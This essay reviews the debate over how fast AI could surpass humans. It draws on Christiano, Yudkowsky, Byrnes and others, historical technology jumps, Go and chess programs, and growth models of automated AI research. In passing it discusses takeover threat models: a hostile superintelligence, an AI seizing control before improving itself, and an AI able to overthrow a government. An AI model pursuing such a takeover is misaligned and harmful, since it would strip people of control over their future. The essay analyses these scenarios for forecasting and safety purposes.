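
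Suppose each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p. The first failure then takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, which is 10 if p is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. A species that gets slightly better at copying can therefore start accumulating knowledge much faster, without a similar jump in any individual's intelligence. AIs learn from human writing from the start, so Ngo doesn't expect later systems to make large gains from acquiring culture.

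Later that year, in another conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), Ngo said that he had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details. Yudkowsky replied that AIs will have advantages humans lacked. Nobody can join human brains into a bigger brain, but developers could much more plausibly run more and more of an AI as one system. He also thinks complicated systems usually contain thresholds somewhere, so if culture was the threshold for humans, people should expect AI to have strange thresholds of its own. Ngo, like Gleave, answered that people will fill in for whatever AIs can't yet do. He thinks humans' rise would have been more gradual if early humans had had another intelligent species to learn from.

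Commenting on Ngo's document, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that a new threshold could come from small reductions in the error rate of each step, which could have very large effects on long chains of reasoning in programming, engineering or management. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. But tasks vary in length, so an AI whose error rate falls steadily will master short ones before long ones. A reader of Ngo's earlier post argued similarly that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on through culture may rise gradually even if each one has a sharp threshold.

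The 2025 supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly accepts Ngo's point, granting that language and science may not be critical thresholds for AI, since AIs had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest better long-term memory or continuous learning as possible missing pieces, but say that nobody knows. They also say that a model just three or four times larger might be enough, like the step from chimpanzees to humans.

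Size alone is a weak candidate, by their own figures. The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) rose from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, a factor of 1,200 in about four years. That equals five or six successive enlargements, each as big as the one from chimpanzee brains to human brains. The models became far more useful, but no single enlargement produced the kind of jump it supposedly produced in apes. Parameters aren't neurons, and the next enlargement could still be the one that matters, but the comparison with apes gives no reason to pick it over any other.

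Yudkowsky says he has more specific ideas about what current systems lack, but he won't publish them in case they help someone build AGI. That may be prudent, but it means nobody else can check whether the ideas support a fast takeoff.

### How far and how fast

Some of the confusion comes from failing to separate how far AI can eventually surpass humans from how long that would take. Suppose AI could reach 1,000 times human ability on some measure, which is about ten doublings. Getting there would take ten years if each doubling took a year, or ten months if each took a month. Facts about transistors and birth canals affect how many doublings to expect above the human level, but they don't determine how long each one takes.

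Drawing a conclusion about AI's speed from the chimpanzee argument requires converting evolutionary time into research time, because the human jump was quick by evolutionary standards. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly 600 million years, and people have been doing AI research for about 70. If the jump began when humans and chimpanzees separated, say six million years ago, it took 1% of the time since nervous systems appeared, which corresponds to about eight months of AI research. If it began with farming 10,000 years ago, it corresponds to about ten hours. The human case fits just as well with Christiano's proposal that AI improvement would overtake human-led improvement when the two were about equally fast, rather than at some far higher speed.

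Recursive self-improvement does bear on speed, and the argument from it counts most clearly against Kurzweil. If AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, it would be odd for the chips to keep improving at exactly the old pace. But Christiano accepts this and expects growth to accelerate. How much it accelerates depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky himself identified the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as the key issue, but the simple argument doesn't include a value for those returns.

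The arguments should have persuaded people that AI wouldn't stop at human level. In 2008 one could reasonably doubt that anyone would build AGI soon, but it was much harder to justify believing that AGI would arrive and then stay about as capable as a person. The arguments should also have made people doubt that economic growth would continue as usual afterwards. They weren't enough to show that the world would skip a four-year doubling of output, let alone that takeoff would last hours. Ngo thought it more useful to group Christiano and Yudkowsky together as believers in fast takeoff, and to contrast them with Hanson's view that AGI merely moves the economy to a steeper exponential curve.

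Yudkowsky once made a fairly specific claim about speed, that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he conceded that the interval was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. Collier says AI has spent plenty of time in that interval. Even if she is right, AI can still go far beyond Einstein.

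### Does the speed matter?

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were putting less weight on speed. In their supplement, they call very rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but say their case doesn't need it. They argue that if AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, everyone dies, whether that happens quickly or slowly. They mention thresholds mainly as a reason to act early. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they argue that nobody could have told from looking at primate brains which ones would lead to a Moon landing, and that AI engineers are in the same position.

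Collier believes the case depends on fast takeoff. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction, then relies on it for the claim that humanity gets only one try at making a superintelligence safe. If progress is continuous, she argues, people will have more than one. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that if an asteroid were heading for Earth, people might know a lot about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it, because failing would be irreversible. It adds that the book's takeover story deliberately uses an AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. Collier then concedes that her wording about an intelligence explosion was too extreme, but she still holds that the book's story requires a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

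The asteroid example shows that people get only one attempt at the final problem, but not how much practice they get beforehand. A slow takeoff gives them more practice, and a continuous one makes it more likely that the lessons still apply. So the speed of takeoff doesn't change what a hostile superintelligence could do, but it may well change the chance that someone builds one. A commenter on *The Problem* makes a related complaint, that MIRI's overall case for catastrophe "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds".

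### One project or many

The simple arguments are weakest on whether one project will take off alone, because they leave out rivals. Several kinds of early human once lived at the same time and only one is left, but this is weak evidence that the same will happen with AI projects, because Neanderthals couldn't study the human brain and copy its design. AI companies can hire each other's researchers and read each other's papers, so a useful change is much less likely to stay with one of them.

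For a single project to win, takeoff must be too fast for others to catch up, and the project must have a large enough lead when it begins. *Foom and Doom 1* expects both, describing a sharp, localised takeoff. Predicting a lone winner is therefore more uncertain than predicting a fast takeoff, because it also depends on the size of the lead.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* says there is no reason why several AIs couldn't take off roughly in parallel, though it says Yudkowsky's default guess is that the first one would seize everything. The book says that the dangerous AIs could number in the thousands, and the supplement says that whether a single AI would come to dominate is "a hard call". Nobody should have found the simple arguments sufficient on this question, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that they were.

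### "People are still nodding along"

Yudkowsky was exasperated when he finished reading "Takeoff speeds" in 2021. He thought Hanson had expected AI to need separate skills for separate domains and to progress smoothly at things like Go. In his view, AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had refuted all of that. He thought Christiano was making largely the same mistakes, and complained that "people are still nodding along". He described gradualist essays as coming from an infinite well, since three months after he answered one there would be another. He thought readers gave up an argument only when events contradicted it, and that even then only about a third of them noticed, without learning the general lesson.

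This complaint is fair to make about anyone who had agreed with Hanson that nothing like GPT-3 would appear, but less fair to make about Christiano's readers. Christiano's main claim was about economic effects, which a Go program doesn't test. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end, so he and Christiano forecast much the same economy for 2021.

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. He said Yudkowsky couldn't claim that events had proved him right without having said in advance what he expected. Ngo later asked what Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, about the abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky could think of little, and said his model wasn't supposed to yield such predictions except in rare cases. Soares says he has been offering his own predictions to critics since 2015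 and that few have asked for them.

Someone who argues only about how capable AI will eventually become can reasonably decline to predict the years before it surpasses people. But then what happens in those years isn't evidence that readers were foolish to doubt a fast takeoff.

In September 2026, RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, reported on an interview in which Soares told Tucker Carlson that he didn't rule out "something crazy" happening on Earth once AIs become superintelligent. That is still mainly a claim about the height of takeoff, but other people were by then changing their minds about its speed. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027, because automated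 AI research would compress so much progress into a single year. This is close to Good's argument from 1965, and Patel came to accept it after three months of debating the question and watching AI advance in fields where people can check the answers.

Christiano has also become more worried about the near future. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If that AI then doubled world output in a year, it would do so before any four-year doubling, which would make the takeoff fast by Christiano's own definition. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Lambert's *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) quotes Ngo,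 who expects the people now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years to prove "directionally correct".

People who take superintelligence seriously still disagree about when and how quickly it will come. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said there was more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, another researcher, put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

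## Do crowded fields still produce sudden jumps?

If Christiano is right, big jumps should be common in neglected fields and rare where many well-funded groups want the same thing. To test this against the past, both sides often cite Go, where in about two years DeepMind's programs went from beating their first professional to being too strong for any human to beat.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

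Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. From about 1980 the best programs gained roughly one stone a year, and by 2012 they played like strong amateurs. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo had learned from records of human games. It used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It passed human level after three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

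Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side against Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated human knowledge, but the program got stronger when DeepMind discarded centuries of it. Hanson had also expected a laboratory to need components from many other companies, but DeepMind pulled ahead almost alone. Yudkowsky thought this was either because Google's special chips weren't generally available or because few other people knew how to make published ideas work. The gains also came without any AI improving itself. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its speed.

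Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, but pointed out that humans also had everything they needed and still took centuries. Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence about how complex a broadly capable system has to be. That seems right about generality, but it doesn't account for DeepMind's lead. The lead was short, however, because in May 2018 Facebook released a program with a similar design that won all 14 of its games against top professionals.

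In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to measure the jump in computer Go. He estimated that programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on Elo, the chess-style rating scale, and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero arrived 11 years early. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences near the top. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of the trend, then settled on about ten. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that made the past look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

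Even ten years is a big jump, but Christiano didn't think it counted against his view, because so few people had invested in Go. AlphaGo took far more engineering work than any earlier Go program, and DeepMind then used radically more computing power to reach superhuman play. He thought the gains from the extra computing power were fairly predictable. If so, a graph of playing strength against spending could be smooth even though the graph against time has a jump.

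A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from a skilled human player to one far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A field that doubled its computing power every year would need five to eight years to achieve that increase. But AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in roughly 25 hours of a single training run.

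Progress that rises smoothly with spending can still be sudden if spending jumps. Christiano accepted that if AI improving AI were like AlphaGo Zero, it would happen extremely fast. He also said takeoff could be faster if the work went from a few individuals to Google spending $10 billion within a few years. Go therefore fits his theory, but it is a weak test of crowded fields because few groups were working on it.

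### Chess as a comparison

Chess is a better test, since programmers had worked on it steadily for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating never jumped by as much as ten years' progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years' progress. Some of it came from the association's switch to faster computers, which happened just as a much stronger program appeared.

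Chess programs also took a long time to pass through the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that they took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best human. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the top program's rating on the Swedish list didn't pass Kasparov's until 2006.

DeepMind later applied much the same self-play method to chess with AlphaZero. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, lost 6 and drew the rest. That result corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, roughly what the best chess programs had been gaining each year. The method therefore put Go about ten years ahead of its trend and chess about one year ahead. The comparison isn't perfect, because top chess programs draw most of their games, which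 leaves less room for a large lead. But it is about the closest these cases come to a controlled experiment on crowding, and it supports Christiano's view.

A crowded field can miss improvements for years and still avoid a sudden jump. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that a recent version of Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994, three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer. If so, much better chess algorithms were possible long before anyone wrote them. Programmers found them a few at a time, so this overhang never produced a jump.

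### Proteins, images and language

AlphaFold 2 is the hardest of the AI cases to reconcile with Christiano's view. Biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for half a century, and since 1994 research groups had tested their methods in a blind contest every two years. On the hardest class of proteins, the winner's typical accuracy had stayed at about 40 out of 100 or lower for a decade. It rose to just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered, and to 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2's typical error was about a third of the runner-up's.

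Many groups were competing, but most were small academic teams, and DeepMind brought the staff and computing power of a large company. A gradualist can fairly say that few of the competitors were well funded. Still, the problem was famous and drug companies had an obvious interest in it, so one might have expected the money to come sooner. The 2018 result was at least an intermediate step, and by the summer of 2021 a university team had published a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2.

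AlexNet, which people often treat as a sudden breakthrough, is a neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012. AI Impacts found that its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but the group had only two earlier years of results from which to estimate that trend.

Language modelling was already fairly crowded when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Facebook all training large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it and over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its average error at predicting text was close to the trend from smaller models, but its ability to do particular tasks improved much less steadily with size. When OpenAI tested several sizes of the model on adding three-digit numbers, the version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% right and the full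 model got about 80%.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano pointed to the 100-fold increase in spending and said GPT-3 was still really dumb. Both agreed it wasn't yet very useful. GPT-3 jumped in size and in some skills, but not in economic value or in how well it predicted text for its size. Christiano's theory is mainly about economic value, so GPT-3 is only weak evidence against it. But smooth average progress offers little reassurance to anyone worried about one particular dangerous skill.

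### Ten jumps of a century or more

A handful of AI cases are too few to show how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers technologies that its researchers or others suspected of having jumped. The researchers chose ways to measure each technology, worked out how fast it had been improving, and expressed each jump as the number of years of earlier progress that had arrived at once. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

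The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found jumps worth ten years or more of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the trends. They called a jump *large* if it was worth at least 100 years, and *robust* if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both.

| Year | Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years |
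|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | about 2,100 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | about 1,300 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude reached | about 230 |
| 1919 | Non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing | about 350 |
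| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | A new superconductor | warmest working temperature | 140 |

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. That is closer to an upper limit than an average, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. In a separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. He supposed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the total. Go isn't among AI Impacts' 21 areas, although the group had identified it as a particularly important case to check, according to Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*. The two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition,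 had no jump of ten years or more.

The chance of a jump also depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates an average of about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. If AI is about to make a great deal of progress in a few years, the second figure is probably the better guide, and it makes a jump look much more likely.

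Neither count measures how crowded each field was. Grace listed as an open question whether trends jump less often when more effort goes directly into improving them. The nearest evidence is that features of a product that are good to have but aren't its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7.

Several of the ten events fit that pattern. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. As Christiano would expect, these jumps were in things that few people were trying to maximise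 or that didn't yet matter much.

The transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile both produced sudden jumps despite competition. A newspaper had offered a large prize for the flight, and many competitors prepared for it as soon as the First World War ended. The missile came out of an arms race between the two superpowers. Both jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before its speed counted. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Airspeed records had only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976. For the missile, a jump was almost unavoidable, because anything thrown across the Atlantic without power for most of the way has to travel far faster than the planes of the time.

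Competition can't remove a threshold like this, since a plane with 95% of the range needed to cross a sea still can't cross it, but several rivals can reach the threshold at about the same time. Grace also notes that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump. If AI has to do a whole job unaided before it transforms an industry, steady improvement by many companies could still produce a sudden effect, and people might foresee it only if they were measuring the right thing.

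Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found a sharp change in the rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace hadn't checked the pattern carefully, but it suggests that more fast progress is likely to follow a jump.

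### Where does a field end?

Whether these cases support Christiano depends on what counts as a field. A critic pointed out that powered flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers took it up, but that many people were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After a sudden takeoff, a gradualist could always say that the winning approach had been an uncrowded field of its own. The same problem arises with Go, because few people worked on Go programs but many worked on neural networks, and AlphaGo Zero used a network design that researchers had developed for recognising images.

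Christiano responded by defining the field by the task. He would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods for something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. In his view, most new technologies start out worse than what they replace, and if the task is important, people notice the new technology and spend heavily on it well before it takes the lead, as they did with solar power and digital computers. He allowed for exceptions and gave a 10–20% chance to the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky imagines.

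This definition makes the theory easier to test. Go was uncrowded by that standard because few people cared enough about Go programs to pay for them. People did care about predicting protein structure, so AlphaFold 2 is evidence against Christiano's view, though the 2018 result weakens that evidence.

Defining a field broadly can also hide sudden jumps, because progress averaged over many parts looks smooth even though one part may have most of the effect. Christiano estimates that the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending. The atomic bomb might look like a modest step in an average over all military technology, even though a single bomb could destroy a city.

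Christiano thinks crowds make progress smooth, but the critic also suggested that smooth progress may attract crowds, and this objection is harder to answer. People will join a field that offers many small, profitable improvements, because they don't need a rare insight to earn a living there. A field that depends on one difficult insight will stay nearly empty until somebody has it. The comparison between chess and Go doesn't rule this out, since programmers may have preferred chess because small improvements to chess programs brought results sooner. If the critic is right, the crowd working on today's AI is evidence that today's methods improve smoothly, but not that nobody will find a better method.

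### A crowd working on the wrong thing

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that AI is in this situation. Nearly all the money goes into large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes doesn't expect them to reach superintelligence. He thinks LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that whoever finds it will reach superintelligence with very little further work.

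His evidence that a powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units and, in his view, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with essentially the same brains went from farming to computers and rockets. A large number of researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and they still can't build anything that does the same.

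*Foom & Doom 1* explains why developers might not sell early versions of a brain-like AI, although gradualists usually reply that someone would. An LLM becomes useful quickly because it copies what people already know how to do. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, and nobody would pay for it while LLMs were still better. By the time it could do something impressive that LLMs couldn't, its developers would have done most of the work. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and two years at most. He also expects that training it would need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. If so, the group that builds it won't need investors, and Christiano's argument about money won't apply.

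The same commenter who estimated AlphaGo Zero's computing needs replied that the first working version would probably be very inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning. A company with a huge data centre could run such a version more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and could use it to automate a lot of AI research. Developers could also get some benefit sooner by combining an early version with LLMs. And a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. The commenter thought 30 pages would be enough to explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from there to useful products took many years of research.

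Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful, or at least harmless, when it appears. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 separate innovations, each was probably worth something by itself, so researchers who found half of them should have a useful result. A third commenter answered that people who copy a finished machine don't have to copy its parts in the order they were invented. A copy of a steam engine may not run until the last part is in place. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version of the algorithm might well do something, but nothing that LLMs couldn't already do better.

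The commenter's point about inefficiency seems the strongest of these, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the new approach early. It only requires the first working version to need a lot of computing power, as first versions in machine learning often have. Large companies would then have the advantage, and the competitors that had ignored the idea would start to spread it. Byrnes is right that this argument fails if the idea works on cheap hardware from the start. Nobody can rule that out, but he offers little evidence for it beyond his estimates of what the brain computes.

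Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 with a $1 million reward, to show that a great prize doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. Mathematicians proved it in November 2026 with the help of AI. The example still shows that able people can look for an answer for a very long time without finding it. But the proof also suggests that such answers are becoming easier to find, and that a secret about intelligence may not stay with a small group if many companies can use AI to look for it.

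In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he was probably surprised by how much LLMs could do. He had stopped predicting that they would "plateau", but he still thought they would never match the human brain in some respects, especially in areas far from their training data.

When the commenter brought up Go, Byrnes offered an imperfect analogy in which LLMs are like the old Go programs and the next kind of AI is like AlphaGo. The commenter pointed out that the old programs weren't much worse than human players. If LLMs are in the same position, they will automate a large share of human work before anything replaces them. The jump Byrnes expects could still come, but in a world AI had already changed a great deal, and perhaps after the four-year doubling Christiano predicted.

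## What happens when AI does the AI research?

People did the research in all of these historical cases. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but engineers at DeepMind designed it and decided what to try next. Once AI can do that work, a company can add researchers by buying chips, and the number of skilled people in a field no longer measures how much effort goes into finding improvements. Whether competition still makes takeoff gradual then depends on how close together rivals automate research and how fast an early lead grows.

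### Two pictures of automated research

In a 2022 reply to Soares's defence of the arguments about recursive self-improvement, Christiano said he expects AI to become better than people at improving AI at roughly the same time as at other jobs. He guessed, using numbers he called made up, that AI would already be superhuman at 15–60% of tasks by the time it surpasses people at improving AI. In this scenario, AI takes over some parts of AI research early while people still add value in others, so research speeds up over several years. The improvements resemble ordinary machine learning research, and companies can learn them from one another as they do now.

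Christiano thought Yudkowsky and Soares had a different picture in mind, in which early AIs can improve some parts of their own design but not the rest, so they make quick gains and then stall. Later, perhaps because of a single innovation, an AI can improve enough of itself that progress keeps accelerating without human help. Until then, people still do most of the research, and the world looks much as it did before. In this picture, the AI's improvements are also so unlike human research that other laboratories can't use them.

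In Christiano's view, the whole industry speeds up together. But if there is a threshold of this kind, the first project to cross it gets far ahead of the rest of the industry, and even a rival a few weeks from crossing it has nothing comparable.

Soares answered that his argument didn't rely on a threshold in self-improvement, because AI might first cross a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. He thought he and Yudkowsky had probably conflated the two ideas in the past. So evidence that AI-run research speeds up smoothly would count against a sudden takeoff through self-improvement, but Soares could still expect one from the other kind of threshold.

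### The chain reaction

"Takeoff speeds" claims that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that way, and compared them to a nuclear reactor. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a million atoms split in the first generation, about 45 split 10,000 generations later when the factor is 0.999, and about 22 billion when it is 1.001.

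*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. The pile was merely warm while its neutron multiplication factor was below 100%. Once the factor passed 100%, the radioactivity would keep climbing, which none of the smaller piles he might have tested would have shown. If AI is similar, companies could get modest help from it for years and learn little about what happens after the next small improvement.

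Yudkowsky agreed that a mediocre self-improver would come before a good one, but thought the gap might be a month, or an hour. His reason was that people took about 10,000 years, a short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI.

The comparison with a reactor has two weaknesses. First, a reactor's multiplication factor depends on its uranium and graphite, which the neutrons don't rearrange. When AI improves AI, the thing that grows also does the improving, so growth can make the next step easier or harder. Second, the speed of growth depends on how long each generation lasts as well as on the factor. With a factor of 1.001, the number of fissions doubles every 693 generations. That takes 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but almost two years if it lasts a day.

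Christiano replied that human researchers already improve AI at some rate, and he expects AI to overtake them when it is "roughly as fast as the humans". He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, when people take a year to double AI's ability. Expecting that would be like predicting that human culture would overtake genetic evolution only once culture had become infinitely fast.

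To illustrate his point, suppose the human contribution to progress stays at 1 while AI's starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The total pace in successive years is 1.1, 1.3, 1.9, 3.7 and 9.1. AI's contribution passes the human one soon after the third figure, and research is already noticeably faster by then. The pace never jumps suddenly, although the last two years would feel very different from the first two.

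Christiano's milestone is AI that doubles the output of the whole field. He said it might then take only another six months to double the pace again, and then three months. This is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's month or hour. Yudkowsky asked whether the milestone would count as unmet if AI sped up everything except journal editors. Christiano said he meant total output, given whatever bottlenecks exist in practice, and that he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers held it back for good. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or couldn't, and then one day started, because the unused ability would be an overhang.

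Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say when AI was as fast as human researchers, and asked when exactly the intelligence of early humans had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, which is close to what economists of AI now do. By 2022, Christiano accepted that such growth models imply a reasonable chance of a fast takeoff by his own output test, but he thought they implied a very low chance of one that lasts weeks or comes from a small team.

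### A formula for the feedback loop

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a version of it to ask what happens if AI takes over all AI research while the supply of chips stays the same. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as staff of OpenAI and of its rival Anthropic. The model can be written as

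growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of software, for instance how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the easy improvements run out. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given effort can produce.

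When people do the research, better software doesn't produce more of them. When AI does it on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Substituting a multiple of S for R turns the right-hand side into a constant times S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves and each doubling takes less time than the last. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

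Davidson gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI writes three research papers in three months, and the papers double the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can now run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes four papers because ideas have become harder to find. Two AIs write four papers in two months, so progress speeds up despite the diminishing returns. If it takes eight papers instead, they need four months and progress slows. λ is 1 in both cases, since two AIs write twice as many papers as one, while r is about 2.4 in the four-paper case and 0.7 in the eight-paper case.

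The value r = 1 is a threshold, but a much gentler one than Yudkowsky's. A reactor with a factor of exactly 1 has constant output, whereas software with r exactly 1 grows exponentially. If β is 1, then after ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, the doubling time has risen by less than 1% with r = 0.999 and fallen by less than 1% with r = 1.001. The two paths eventually separate, but nobody would notice a difference when r crosses 1. A sudden change would need something the formula leaves out, such as an innovation that abruptly raises the share of research AI can do.

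### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last rules out a fizzle. In his 2023 talk, Davidson described earlier evidence from image recognition as borderline, because the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first.

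Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation also takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

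This result depends on the sizes of λ and β, not only on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd in a field where people duplicate one another's work. Ord describes λ as at most 1 for that reason. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but reaching ten times today's pace would take about 32 months.

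Estimates of r from historical data may also be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, helps a great deal in large training runs and much less in small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have found fewer improvements of that kind.

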